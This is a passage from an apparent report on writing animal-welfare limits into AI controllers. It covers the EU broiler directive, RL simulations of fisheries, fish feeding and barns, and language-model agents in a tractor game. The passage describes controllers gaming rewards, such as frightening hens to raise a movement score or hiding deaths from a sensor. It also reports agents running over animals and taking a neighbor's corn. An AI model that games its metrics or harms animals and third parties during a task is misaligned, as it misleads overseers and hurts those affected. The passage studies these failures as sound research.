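Living things often do best in the middle of a range. A controller can score zero while temperature, body condition or lake level stays between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and lose points in proportion to the distance outside. Hayes and colleagues describe a lake where shore residents want the level kept within a range to avoid floods and protect recreation and wildlife, while farmers downstream want water for irrigation. A range removes the reward for pushing any one quantity to an extreme, which addresses part of the worry about maximization. But this works only if nothing else in the objective rewards moving the quantity in one direction. If the controller also minimizes a fuel bill, it will stay at the cheap end of the range, and the range then acts only as two constraints.

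Another approach ranks the goals instead of weighing them. Under *strict priority*, the controller first finds the policies with the least harm and then chooses the most profitable of those. This appeals to people who think that no sum of money justifies cruelty. Hayes and colleagues note that many would find adding ethical factors to economic results unacceptable. If the rule is applied literally, profit almost never affects the choice, because two policies rarely cause exactly the same harm. For example, every increase in airflow lowers ammonia a little, so the controller runs the fans at full speed all winter, whatever the heating bill.

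The usual repair to a priority list treats all harm below a threshold as equal, which makes the list resemble a constraint. But on a night so cold that the heaters cannot keep up, no policy meets every limit, so a constrained problem has no solution, while a priority list still does. The list might put warmth for the chicks first, ammonia second and fuel third, and the controller would get as close as it could to each limit in that order. Someone should decide the order in advance.

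Designers can also make some actions unavailable, as with the fixed watering cap in *Mímir*. Some robots have a safety layer that overrides dangerous commands before they reach the motors. Such bans are easy to check and do not depend on the learned part of the system behaving well. However, harm may still come from what the program fails to do, or from a combination of permitted actions. For example, a controller that is not allowed to switch off the fans can still run them for only ten seconds an hour.

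### Referring the decision to a person

All of these forms require the designer to know what to protect and how much. The designer can instead give the controller several candidate objectives, each with a probability, and have it refer the decision to a person when the objectives would lead to different actions.

Suppose the controller could save $40 tonight by cutting ventilation. It estimates a 90% chance that this would do $10 of harm to the birds and a 10% chance that it would do $500, perhaps because a lung infection is spreading. If it considered only the likelier figure, it would cut the ventilation and expect to gain $30. But the expected harm is $59, so cutting would lose $19 on average. Suppose waking the grower to ask costs $5. If the grower knows which figure is right, the controller can gain $30 in nine cases out of ten and leave the ventilation alone in the tenth. Asking is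 then worth $27 − $5 = $22 on average, which is better than either cutting without asking or doing nothing.

If the controller puts the chance of serious harm below about 1.1%, it acts without asking. If its designers never listed the infection, it treats the chance as zero and will never ask, however sick the birds are. The person may also give the wrong answer. A grower who gets six such calls a night will start approving them half asleep, and paying for the propane may also influence the grower's decision. Here too, the birds' interests count only if the person consulted cares about them.

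Hayes and colleagues favour consulting people earlier. The program would compute a set of policies that make different compromises, and the people responsible would choose among the actual results. If their priorities changed, they could switch policies without retraining the program.

### A real limit: the European broiler directive

The European Union's directive on broiler chickens contains most of these forms. Its central limit is a cap on stocking density that applies at all times. The cap is 33 kilograms per square metre, and national governments may allow higher caps of 39 and 42.

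| Cap (kg per m²) | Main conditions | Birds of 2.5 kg in a house of 2,000 m² |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Basic rules on litter, light, ventilation and inspection | 26,400 |
| 39 | Also notice to the authorities, records of the equipment, and caps on gases, heat and humidity | 31,200 |
| 42 | Also no faults found in official checks over two years, use of a guide to good practice, and low mortality in at least seven flocks in a row | 33,600 |

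In houses stocked above 33 kilograms per square metre, the directive caps carbon dioxide at 3,000 ppm and ammonia at 20 ppm at every moment. The humidity limit applies to a 48-hour average, which may not exceed 70% in cold weather, so a day at 80% followed by a day at 60% complies. Less crowded houses only have to meet general requirements on overheating and excessive moisture. The directive also forbids a specific action, withdrawing feed more than 12 hours before the expected time of slaughter.

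The mortality condition for the top tier is a formula. In each of the seven flocks, cumulative mortality must stay below

1% + 0.06% × slaughter age in days

At 42 days, the limit is 3.52%, or 1,056 deaths in a flock of 30,000. The directive's method is slightly stricter because it divides each day's deaths by the birds still present that day and adds up the daily rates. If deaths are spread evenly, the limit is about 1,038 deaths.

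A controller that maximizes the weight of chicken the house produces will take the 42-kilogram tier if it can, because that allows 27% more birds than the basic tier. It will order extra chicks to offset expected deaths, so that the survivors reach the cap on their last day. It can produce more by *thinning*, which means sending some birds to slaughter early. A house with 42,000 birds reaches the cap when they weigh 2 kilograms each. If 12,000 are then removed, the other 30,000 can grow to 2.8 kilograms before the house reaches the cap again. This raises the yield from 84,000 kilograms to 108,000, and the house reaches the legal limit twice in the life of one flock. On cold nights the controller will ventilate just enough to keep both gases within their caps.

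Mortality needs more care because the penalty comes all at once. On a plain reading, one bad flock breaks the run of seven, and the house's density cap drops to 39 kilograms per square metre until it has seven good flocks again, which takes nearly a year at the usual pace. The house holds 2,400 fewer birds in each of those flocks, or 16,800 fewer in all. (The authorities can make an exception if the keeper shows that the cause was beyond his control.) A careful controller would therefore keep mortality well below the limit. A controller already close to the limit could make it easier to pass by keeping the flock longer, as long as fewer than 0.06% of the birds die each day (about 18 in a flock of 30,000) and the density cap leaves room.

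A worse option is to leave crippled birds alive, because the mortality figure also counts culled birds. The chicken buyer's mortality bonus creates the same incentive. The directive forbids this, since workers must treat or immediately kill any bird that is seriously injured or can barely walk and is likely to suffer. But when a flock is near the mortality limit, a farm can be penalized for culling those birds as required. The culling rule also depends on somebody finding the bird, and inspecting 30,000 chickens twice a day at one second per bird would take almost 17 hours.

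The directive sets no numerical limit on several harms. A lame bird that survives until slaughter does not raise the house's mortality figure. Neither does a bird that dies in the truck, although the slaughterhouse records that death and an official veterinarian checks whether the farm's figures are plausible. The veterinarian also looks for "abnormal levels" of contact dermatitis, the burns that wet litter leaves on feet and legs, but the directive does not define abnormal. It does not limit growth rate either. Animal Law Europe's campaign brief *A Lifetime of Suffering* adds that farms need not provide anything to keep the birds active.

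*Welfare of broilers on farm* (2023), a scientific opinion written for the EU by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), identified 19 highly relevant harms to broilers and their parent flocks, including bone damage, trouble walking, and the inability to forage or explore. By the omission theorem, a controller that maximizes output would let most of these harms get worse wherever doing so freed resources for growth. EU lawmakers knew the directive was incomplete, and in its preamble they asked the European Commission to consider thresholds for signs of poor welfare found after slaughter.

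### EFSA's advice and the 2026 revision

EFSA's advice would greatly tighten the existing limits and add new ones. Its plain-language summary, *Welfare of broilers on farm*, recommends substantially lower densities and growth of at most 50 grams a day. The campaign group CIWF (2023) lists a maximum density of 11 kilograms per square metre among the full recommendations. The trade outlet WATTAgNet reports that the panel of scientists concluded that current densities impair welfare and that foot burns increase above 11 kilograms per square metre. Agriland reports a recommended ammonia limit of 15 ppm.

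In the 2,000-square-metre house, a limit of 11 kilograms per square metre allows 8,800 birds. FeedNavigator's *EU farming organizations aghast at EFSA broiler and hen welfare recommendations* (2023) reports that farm groups called the figure "most shocking" and calculated that barns would hold 72% fewer birds. That percentage is correct for a house now stocked at 39 kilograms per square metre. The growth limit of 50 grams a day would also bind, because a bird that reaches 2.5 kilograms in 42 days gains nearly 59 grams a day. At 50 grams, it would need another week. Unlike a density cap, a growth limit restricts the choice of breed.

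EFSA also wants to measure the condition of the birds, through total mortality, wounds, rejected carcasses and foot burns. A limit on foot burns would flag wet litter whatever its cause, and the grower could choose the cheapest way to keep feet healthy. But the slaughterhouse finds the burns after the bird has lived with them, so such a measure can improve conditions for the next flock but not this one.

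The EU is revising the law. In its livestock strategy of July 2026, the Commission promised a targeted proposal on hens and broilers by the end of the year (Adams, *EU publishes livestock strategy*, 2026). The proposal would phase out cages, end the killing of day-old male chicks, introduce practical welfare indicators on farms and set equivalent rules for imports. The Commission planned to present it on 9 December, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026), which reported on a leaked draft that could still change.

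The caps of 33, 39 and 42 kilograms, and those on ammonia and carbon dioxide, do not appear in any of the accounts of the draft. The cost estimate suggests that the density caps will not fall far. The draft puts the extra cost at 0.014 euro cents per kilogram of broiler meat, according to Rios Herruzo's *La UE se abre a una nueva era de bienestar en aves* (2026). A barn with 72% fewer birds would have to spread its rent, loans and labour over far less meat, which would raise the cost per kilogram by much more. The 2007 limits still apply for now. The Netherlands plans to change its own density rules on 1 January 2027 because the Commission judged that they did not comply with EU law, according to Nieuwe Oogst's *Nederland past regels voor bezettingsdichtheid vleeskuikens aan* (2026).

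The draft does address one of the unmeasured harms. Rios Herruzo reports that farms would have to assess how well their broilers can walk. Olivér Várhelyi, the commissioner in charge, had spoken of an approach "based more on outcomes", according to The Brussels Times' *Animal welfare*. A duty to report lameness is weaker than a limit on it, since a controller that maximizes output can report a high figure and change nothing. The duty would affect the choice of breed or density only if a bad score had consequences for the farm, such as losing its place in a higher density tier.

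## Simulations: learned controllers for fish stocks, fish cages and barns

Between 2021 and 2025, researchers used reinforcement learning, almost entirely in simulators, to train programs that set fishing quotas, feed farmed fish and ventilate barns. The papers include the reward formulas, so readers can check which interests counted in training and what happened to the others.

### Quotas for a single stock

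*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) begins with a problem that mathematicians had already solved. Each year the program observes the size of a fish stock and sets a quota. The reward is the year's catch, with later catches discounted by the usual factor γ. The best policy is to leave the same amount of fish in the sea every year, so the fleet catches any surplus above that amount at once and doesn't fish when the stock is below it.

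The program was not given the equation for the stock's growth, yet over 100 simulated runs its total reward was indistinguishable from the optimum. It set slightly low quotas, mainly when the stock was large, so a few more fish than necessary stayed in the sea. The low quotas were an accident of training. Very large stocks seldom occurred in the simulator, so the program had little training on them, and its mistakes there barely reduced its reward. The same kind of mistake could have left too few fish.

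Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then gave the program the records of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The stock fell throughout that period, and catches fell only in proportion to it. The program's quotas were well below the actual catches, and it would eventually have closed the fishery. Nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered. Although its reward counted only catch, the program recommended closure because future catches depended on the stock. As Clark showed, this protection can fail when the stock grows slowly and the discount rate is high. The reward also leaves out how the fish die and what else the nets bring up.

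A second experiment put an ecosystem into the reward directly:

r = bX − cA²

X is the ecosystem's condition, b is the value of each unit of it, A is the year's conservation effort and c sets the cost of that effort. In the simulation the environment gets steadily worse. Once stress passes 0.215 on the model's scale, the ecosystem collapses, and it recovers only if stress falls back to 0.165. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared the learned policy with a rule of thumb that exactly offsets each year's deterioration. That rule keeps the system close to the threshold, and random shocks eventually push most runs over it. The learned policy used a lot of conservation effort at the start to move away from the threshold, and its reward overtook the rule's after about 200 steps.

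When the ecosystem did collapse, the program usually rescued it. In 3 runs out of 100, however, the ecosystem had deteriorated so far that the program stopped all conservation. Cost rises with the square of effort, so tripling effort in one year to achieve a fast rescue costs nine times as much. In these runs, the expected benefit was smaller than the cost. Like a penalty weight, b allows the ecosystem to be traded off against cost, so someone who considers the ecosystem irreplaceable would need a constraint instead.

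### Quotas when fish differ in age

A hundred young fish can weigh as much as ten old ones, so a program that observes only total weight can't distinguish them. In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) examined whether this matters for walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in about 30 specially licensed lakes in Alberta, Canada. Their simulated population has 20 age classes, and in 2.5% of years, 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish survive.

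The program observes a survey estimate of the stock's weight, with an error of about 10%, and in one version also the average weight of a fish. Its action is the share of catchable fish that anglers may take that year. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trained it separately on three rewards, where Y is the weight of the year's catch:

- total catch: Y
- steady catch: Y^0.6
- trophy fishing: the part of Y that comes from fish over 10 years old

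The exponent in the second reward favours regular catches. Two equal years score 32% more than one double catch followed by an empty year.

They compared the learned rules with simpler ones. One takes the same share every year, about 13% when the aim is total catch. Another is the Canadian government's default precautionary rule, which closes the fishery when the stock is below 40% of a reference size and allows the full share only above 80%. The table gives average scores over 1,000-year simulations. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

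| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Rule of the same shape, with optimized thresholds | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned, from stock weight | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned, from stock weight and average fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

When the goal was total catch or steady catch, the neural networks did no better than a well-tuned one-line rule. When the goal was trophy fishing, the program that also observed average weight scored about 32% higher than the best alternative. It learned to stop fishing after a large generation hatched, wait until those fish were 10 to 15 years old, and then take about 75% of the catchable fish in a single year.

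Anglers start catching these walleye at about age five, so a seven-year-old fish can die on a hook without adding to the trophy reward. The program spares such fish only because they may grow to trophy size. The reward also doesn't count the years in which the lake is closed to anglers.

The near-ties in the first column may be more useful to people who care about the omitted interests. Some of those rules call for steady fishing and others for fishing in bursts, yet the total catch is almost the same. The omission theorem assumed that every interest competes with the objective for resources, and here some apparently don't. The objective still gives no preference to the pattern that is better for the lake, but requiring the optimizer to choose that pattern might reduce the catch very little. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues conclude that managers have a good deal of room to pursue other goals,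 even where the law tells them to maximize yield.

### The Forecast Trap

Someone has to choose the model of the fish stock on which a program trains. Boettiger (2022) showed in *The Forecast Trap* that choosing the model that predicts best, though natural, can lead to both fewer fish and lower earnings.

An invented example shows how. Suppose a stock's yearly growth is greatest, at 10,000 tonnes, when 50,000 tonnes are left in the sea. Ignoring discounting, the best policy is to leave 50,000 tonnes every year and land the rest. Two models are available to the manager:

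- Model 1 has the peak in the right place but makes growth twice as fast as it is. The manager leaves 50,000 tonnes, expects 20,000 tonnes of growth and gets 10,000. The forecast is badly wrong every year, and the catch is the largest possible.
- Model 2 puts the peak at 30,000 tonnes and predicts growth of 8,500 tonnes there. The manager leaves 30,000 tonnes and gets 8,400. The forecast is almost perfect, but the catch is 16% smaller than it could be and the stock left in the sea is 40% smaller.

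The best policy depends on where the growth curve peaks, but a forecast's score depends on the curve's height at the stock sizes that occur. A manager using model 2 never leaves 50,000 tonnes in the sea, so the manager never sees that the stock would grow faster at that size, and the catches keep matching the model's predictions.

Boettiger simulated a manager who began with 99% confidence in the model that led to good decisions and revised that confidence each year by comparing forecasts with observations. After one round, almost all the confidence had moved to the model that forecast better but led to overfishing. Learning lowered the value of the catch by 58% compared with keeping the first model. When the manager could choose among 42 models, the loss was 32%.

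A conservation term in the objective doesn't prevent this. In another of Boettiger's examples, a manager sets fishing effort for striped bass and river herring. Cormorants and bass both eat the herring, which nobody counts. The objective puts half its weight on the cormorant population and splits the rest between the two catches. One model predicted bass and cormorant numbers accurately, but the policy based on it led to steady declines and only 38% of the attainable score. The policy based on a cruder model, whose forecasts were far off for both species, scored close to the maximum. A manager using the accurate model would see the cormorants decline as predicted and conclude that nothing better was possible.

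Boettiger doesn't claim to know how common the trap is in real fisheries, but he expects it more often where systems are complex and only partly observed, as most fisheries are. He suggests considering a wide range of models, occasionally trying a quota that isn't optimal under any of them, and preferring policies that do acceptably under all the models over the best policy under one. An RL program trained only on model 2 would learn to leave 30,000 tonnes, however good the training. Boettiger also mentions training programs across many different simulators, but warns that such methods bring risks that researchers don't yet understand well.

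### Feeding fish in cages

Feed is a large cost in fish farming, and it can be automated without any sensor on the fish. Chahid, N'Doye and colleagues (2021), in *Fish Growth Trajectory Tracking via Reinforcement Learning in Precision Aquaculture*, trained a program to feed simulated Nile tilapia. It observes a fish's weight and age and chooses a feeding rate f, a fraction of the largest daily ration. For tanks on land, it also chooses the water temperature. The reward is

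r = −[((w − w*)/w*)² + λf²]

where w is the fish's weight and w* is the target weight for its age, taken from a growth experiment in Thailand. The program uses Q-learning, which fills in a table with the long-run reward to expect from each action at each weight and age, and then picks the action with the highest entry.

The weight λ sets how much growth to give up to save feed. Chahid and colleagues adjusted it by trial until the compromise looked good, and used 0.5. At that value, giving a full ration lowers the reward for one step as much as having a fish 71% away from its target weight, and a half ration lowers it as much as having a fish 35% away. The program still feeds the fish because one that falls behind now will also be behind at later steps, and the reward will be lower at each of them.

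The shape of the penalty matters as well as its weight. In a comparison for tanks by Chahid and colleagues, the simulated fish ended at 417 grams after eating 436 grams of feed when the penalty used f², and at 359 grams when it used f. Because f is less than 1, it is larger than f², so the same ration incurred a larger penalty. Neither formula includes a measure of the fish's welfare.

The reward depends on only one property of the fish, its weight. It doesn't penalize hunger in a fish at its target weight, and a lower ration improves the score. The penalty is the same for a fish 10% too light as for one 10% too heavy. The reward has no term for injury, disease, water quality or death. The simulator follows a single representative fish, so it can't model fish crowding others away from the feed, and it holds dissolved oxygen constant however much the fish eats.

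Two of the same researchers added some of this in a follow-up, *Model-based versus model-free feeding control and water quality monitoring* (Aljehani, N'Doye and Laleg-Kirati, 2023), which simulated groups of 10 and 25 fish that could die from ammonia. The researchers kept the same Q-learning reward and compared the program with three other feeders. One switches between a high and a low ration. Another is a standard industrial (PID) controller, which responds to the size, duration and rate of change of the error. The third is a predictive controller, which uses the growth model to plan several steps ahead. The table shows the results when ammonia briefly rose above its critical level.

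| Controller | Deaths among 10 fish | Feed, grams | Deaths among 25 fish | Feed, grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High–low switch | 1 | 2,835 | 4 | 4,608 |
| PID | 1 | 3,291 | 4 | 4,106 |
| Predictive | 1 | 2,929 | 4 | 3,729 |
| Q-learning | 0 | 707 | 0 | 980 |

The learned program scored very well on its own reward. It followed the target weight more closely than the other controllers, lost no fish and used about a quarter as much feed as the predictive controller. Aljehani and colleagues warn, however, that it may underfeed the fish.

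There are other reasons to treat these figures with caution, and they are better evidence about the simulation than about tilapia. In the 2021 study, one fish ate 436 grams to reach 417 grams, so 707 grams of feed seems very little for ten fish. In the model's equations, the death rate depends on ammonia, which followed a preset course that feeding didn't alter, so it is hard to see how a feeding policy could have reduced deaths.

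Aljehani and colleagues also built a second predictive controller. Its objective also penalizes deviations from desired levels of temperature, oxygen and ammonia, and it can adjust all three. No fish died in groups of either size, and by their calculation it used 14.3% less feed on average than the first predictive controller. But the new controller also had more equipment, so the comparison can't show how much the extra penalties contributed. In a net cage in open water, a farmer can't directly adjust ammonia.

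### Ventilating barns

Zheng (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ventilation System Control in Pig Buildings*, a master's thesis, simulated a room in Indiana with 58 pigs of about 98 kilograms each. Every five minutes the program observes the time, the sunlight and the temperatures indoors and outdoors, and then picks one of four fan speeds. The reward is

r = −10P − d

where P is the fan's power in kilowatts and d is the number of degrees by which the room is outside the range from 15 to 23 °C. A tenth of a kilowatt therefore costs as much as one degree of discomfort.

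Zheng tested the program on two days in each of three seasons, against a fixed rule based on Dutch climate guidelines.

| Test days | In range, learned | In range, fixed rule | Electricity saved by the learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 99% | 81% | 18% |
| Spring | 90% | 57% | 30% |
| Summer | 92% | 43% | 7% |

The fixed rule was a weak baseline. It ran the fan at full speed only once the temperature reached 24 °C, a degree above the top of Zheng's scoring range. Zheng calls its performance surprisingly poor and suggests that it was limited by its four fixed fan speeds and by reacting only to the current temperature, while the learned program could anticipate the heat of the day.

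The reward does not account for humidity, carbon dioxide or ammonia in the air the pigs breathe. Ammonia is also missing from the simulated room, because Zheng simplified the building by removing the manure pits and the fans that ventilate them. The fan uses about the same energy per cubic metre of air at most speeds, so the 30% saving in spring means roughly 30% less air passed through the room. In a real barn, that air would have carried away moisture and gas. Zheng recommends adding humidity and carbon dioxide in future work.

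One of Zheng's supervisors at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, Congcong Sun, has worked on a similar program for chickens. Sun (2025), in *Intelligent Control and Robotic for Precision Livestock Farming*, a conference presentation, describes the reward as "Chicken welfare & Cooling efficiency". The formula amounts to

R = −|T_in − T_target| − λ_P P − λ_ε ε

where P is power use and ε is a further penalty that the slides don't define. Chicken welfare is the first term, the number of degrees between the house and its target temperature. The program decides when and how to run the cooling system, and Sun's group tested it on a simulated version of a barn in Arcen, in the Netherlands, with weather from the second half of July 2019. Sun reports that it struck the best balance between heat stress and energy use, compared with the barn's existing controls and with running all the cooling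 at full power. Preventing heat stress entirely would take a larger ventilation system, which no change to the reward can supply.

Calling this term welfare is generous even if heat is the only concern. Evaporative cooling lowers the temperature by adding water to the air. Chickens cool themselves by panting, which works less well in humid air, so a drop of three degrees on the thermometer may bring them less relief than the score suggests. Adding humidity isn't difficult. Sun also presents a predictive controller for a farm with 88 sows in the humid south of China, which minimizes

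λ_T(T − T_ref)² + λ_H(H − H_ref)² + λ_E u²

where H is relative humidity and u is the setting of the ventilation.

Another of the group's projects controls a scrubber, a device that sprays acidic water through the air leaving a poultry house and removes 90% of the ammonia on average. The objective is to bring the ammonia concentration in the outgoing air to a target. This protects the land downwind but not the birds, which breathe the air before it is cleaned.

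The clearest attempt to write harm to individual animals into a learned controller is in the group's work on robots that clear manure from dairy barns. Sun's slides compare four programs moving among simulated cows:

| Training method | Behaviour among the cows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | Moves aggressively and often hits cows |
| RL with some actions blocked | Avoids cows, but follows their movement and can get stuck in loops |
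| RL trained on its worst outcomes (conditional value at risk) | Reaches its destination with minor collisions |
| RL with several separate objectives | Reaches its destination without collisions, but searches for longer |

These are descriptions of example runs, without collision rates, and the group compared its own method (the last) with the alternatives. They still show that how designers write the limit changes what happens to the cows. A count of collisions is also a narrow measure of harm, because it would leave out the disturbance to a cow that gets up from her resting place ten times a day to let the robot past.

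### A greenhouse for comparison

Lettuce has no feelings to leave out, which makes a greenhouse a useful contrast. Xiao, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Grower-in-the-Loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Climate Control*, trained a program that observes the weather, the indoor climate, the hour and the weight of the crop. Every hour it can raise, lower or keep the temperature setting, the carbon dioxide setting and the ventilation rate, which gives 27 possible actions. The reward is

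value of new growth − cost of heat − cost of carbon dioxide − penalty

and the penalty applies when temperature, carbon dioxide or humidity leaves a permitted range.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a grower's advice would help if it was imperfect. They simulated a grower who always favours the fastest growth at that moment, whatever the heating costs. A program trained on this grower's approval alone earned 63% less than one trained normally. They then combined the advice with the ordinary reward in several ways. Profit rose by 8.4% when the grower's precise recommendations made certain actions more likely during training, and by 6.8% when the program sometimes took the action that the grower would rate highest. Profit fell by 9.4% when they added the grower's approval to the reward.

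The altered reward is r + βF, where F is the estimated approval and β is its weight. If advice only affects actions, the program tries the grower's idea and keeps it if it makes money. But if approval is part of the reward, an action can score well without making money. Xiao and colleagues reduced β to zero over the first 80% of training, and the program still produced a lighter crop and a lower profit. They add that the gains may depend on the learning algorithm they used.

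This is a reason to keep expert advice out of the reward only if profit is the right goal. For lettuce it more or less is, so a grower who ignores heating costs is making a mistake. A veterinarian who wants more fresh air in a chicken house than profit justifies has a different goal, the birds' welfare. If her advice only influences which actions the program tries, training will discard it wherever it reduces profit. For the birds to benefit, her advice has to change the reward or limit the permitted actions, and some loss of profit may be necessary to get the intended result.

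### What simulation cannot show

The programs were small by current standards (Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trained theirs in under two hours on one graphics processor). Stronger training methods could fix some of these faults, such as odd quotas and wasted fan power, but they would not add a term that is missing from the reward.

A simulator can't reveal a harm that its equations leave out. Zheng's model omits the harm ammonia does to pigs, and Chahid's omits fighting over food among tilapia. Running such a model more times makes its results more precise but doesn't add the missing harms. A good match with farm records isn't enough either, because the records come from farms run in the usual way. A learned controller may create conditions outside that range, where the model may no longer be accurate, a problem known as extremal Goodhart.

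The simulations also leave out people's ability to depart from the controller's decisions. In the simulated fisheries, crews land the catch the policy sets, but real crews can misreport their catch or discard fish, and a grower can override the controller's fan settings.

Retraining a controller on live animals would correct some of these errors, but the animals would suffer from its mistakes as it learned. Chahid and colleagues' program for floating cages needed more than 10,000 simulated growing cycles to settle on a policy, and it learned partly by trying bad rations. To avoid harming the fish, they propose starting on a real farm with the policy learned in simulation and limiting further experiments. That is sensible, but it leaves most of the simulator's mistakes in the policy used on real fish. Sun lists learning from few samples on live systems among the field's open problems, along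 with delayed sensor readings and poorly specified rewards.

A real barn doesn't produce a welfare score for a program to learn from. In *Poultry Farm Intelligence*, Panagi, Karatsiolis and colleagues (2025) describe a monitoring system they installed on a commercial egg farm. It advises the farmer and does not use RL. It estimates the flock's welfare from how much the birds move, whether they make unusual sounds and whether the feeders are running, though the researchers acknowledge that finding a single reliable measure of a flock's welfare remains a challenge. Such signals can help a farmer who checks the birds after an alert, but they would be risky as a reward, because a program rewarded for movement could score higher by frightening the hens.

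## Experiments with language-model agents

The programs in the fishery and barn simulations learned from a numerical reward. A language-model agent gets its goal in words and has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about animals, so it might spare an animal that its goal doesn't mention. Researchers have tested language models on shared fish stocks since 2024 and, since 2026, on choices that kill or exploit individual animals.

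### A pig in the way

In HarvestBench, the tractor game, each of nine models played 30 shifts. In every shift the model ran two tractors that carried corn across a pasture with nine farm animals and nine wild ones. An autopilot steered. When something blocked the route, the tractor stopped, and a copy of the model with no memory of earlier decisions chose what to do. It could drive on without using extra fuel, swerve around the obstacle, or leave the pasture by a much longer route. Swerving usually used 2 extra units of fuel from a tank of about 200, but in about a fifth of cases it used none.

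Brazilek and colleagues recorded 7,201 decisions. They used rocks to check that the models understood the game, since hitting a rock wastes 10 units of fuel and dents the tractor. Every model avoided at least about 99% of the rocks, so a model that drove over a pig had probably understood its options. Hay bales were a second check, because flattening a bale carries no penalty, just like flattening a pig. Six of the models flattened bales far more often than animals, so general caution about obstacles doesn't explain why those six spared the animals.

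The table gives the share of animal encounters in which the model drove on. The first two columns of figures are for the briefing that includes the undefined "morality" criterion.

| Model | "Morality" scored | Same, minus four bullets on driving | "Morality" not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | about 1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 0% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 100% |
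| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | about 1% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 3–5% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | about 3% | no comparable run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | about 4% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | not run | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | about 99% | 98.8% |

The last two models answer immediately, while the others are reasoning models, which write out their thinking first. Among the six reasoning models with a comparable run, removing the word "morality" from the briefing raised the kill rate to at least 84%. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 described one pig as a living creature in its written reasoning and took a detour when the briefing mentioned morality, but described the same pig in the same place as an obstacle and drove over it when the briefing didn't. With reasoning switched off, Haiku drove over 94.3% of animals even though the briefing mentioned morality.

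The crews lost very little by sparing the animals. Each tractor had enough fuel to bring in its whole harvest without hitting anything, and none ran out. GPT-5.6 Terra killed 3 animals in 712 encounters and still harvested more of its own corn than any other model. However, a model could not know when it made each decision that its fuel would last, because it saw only how much fuel the detour would use and how much was left in the tank.

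The third column exists because four outdated bullets stayed in the briefing by accident. They explained how to steer the tractor square by square, which the model did in an earlier version of the game before an autopilot took over. They covered moves, fuel, harvesting and messages, and repeated that the tractor flattens, without penalty, anything except a rock. When Brazilek and colleagues removed them, Gemini 2.5 Flash's kill rate fell from 38.7% to about 4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 17.8% to about 3%. Further tests on Gemini found no single bullet responsible. Replacing all four with a passage of the same length about the weather and the radio left the rate near 5%, so the length of the briefing wasn't the cause either. Gemini's reasoning mentioned morality at 65% of encounters with the bullets and 94% without them.

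This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect animals with a sentence about morality, because a real farm agent would have pages of operating instructions. It also means that a kill rate reflects both the model and its briefing. The ranking in the middle of the table depends on four lines of the briefing that the experiment was not designed to test, although the kill rates of models at the two ends barely changed.

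All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by margins of 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If each model were equally likely to kill either group more often, all nine would differ in the same direction only about 4 times in 1,000. Every model killed boars more often than pigs. The briefing doesn't specify which animals belong to the farm, and Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. They add that some of the wild animals, such as mice and opossums, may count as pests. Under either explanation, the models gave less protection to animals that had no owner to complain about their deaths.

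### Wording a limit for a language model

When Brazilek and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that the crew would be scored on its treatment of animals, both models' kill rates fell below 1%. Asking for good conduct was much less effective.

| Briefing (all mention "morality") | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals not mentioned | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Model told that the shift is an evaluation | 10.1% | 5.8% |
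| Model told that treatment of animals is scored | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Both models come from one company, and the score was only mentioned in the briefing, so the models never received a number they could try to raise. A farm that scored its agent on dead animals would have to count them, and an agent that saw its results could improve the count by keeping animals away from the sensor that records deaths.

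Naming one harm also doesn't reduce the others. The neighbor's field lay closer to the barn, and every model took corn from it. Adding "morality" to the briefing didn't significantly change how much they took. One likely reason is that the game stopped the tractor and prompted the model about each animal, but never about theft. For a moral instruction to work, software around the model may need to detect the harm and prompt the model to consider it.

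The amount of fuel needed to swerve had a weaker and less predictable effect. A controller with a fixed penalty for each dead animal would swerve up to a certain fuel use and drive on above it. Claude Sonnet 5 instead changed gradually, from a 17% kill rate when swerving used 1 unit of fuel to 38.7% when it used 8. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% of animals at the highest fuel use, and GPT-5 mini showed no clear response. Four of the six models tested killed detectably more animals as swerving used more fuel. Some models drove over animals even when the detour used no extra fuel, which a controller with any positive penalty would not do.

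Target ranges are suitable limits for quantities such as temperature or body condition. In simple text simulations, language models have generally kept one quantity within a healthy range, but when they had to keep several in range at once, they have often started increasing one quantity without limit.

The surest protection in HarvestBench would be to take the decision away from the model. The game's software already detects the animal and stops the tractor, so it could also steer around the animal without asking the model. Hitting the animal would then be a forbidden action, as in the earlier theory, and no wording in the briefing could weaken that rule. However, this approach covers only harms that the software can recognize, and a fan controller, for example, cannot recognize that a hen is lame.

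### Shared fish stocks

The older tests concern populations. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model fish the same lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently. The five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if each takes 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left.

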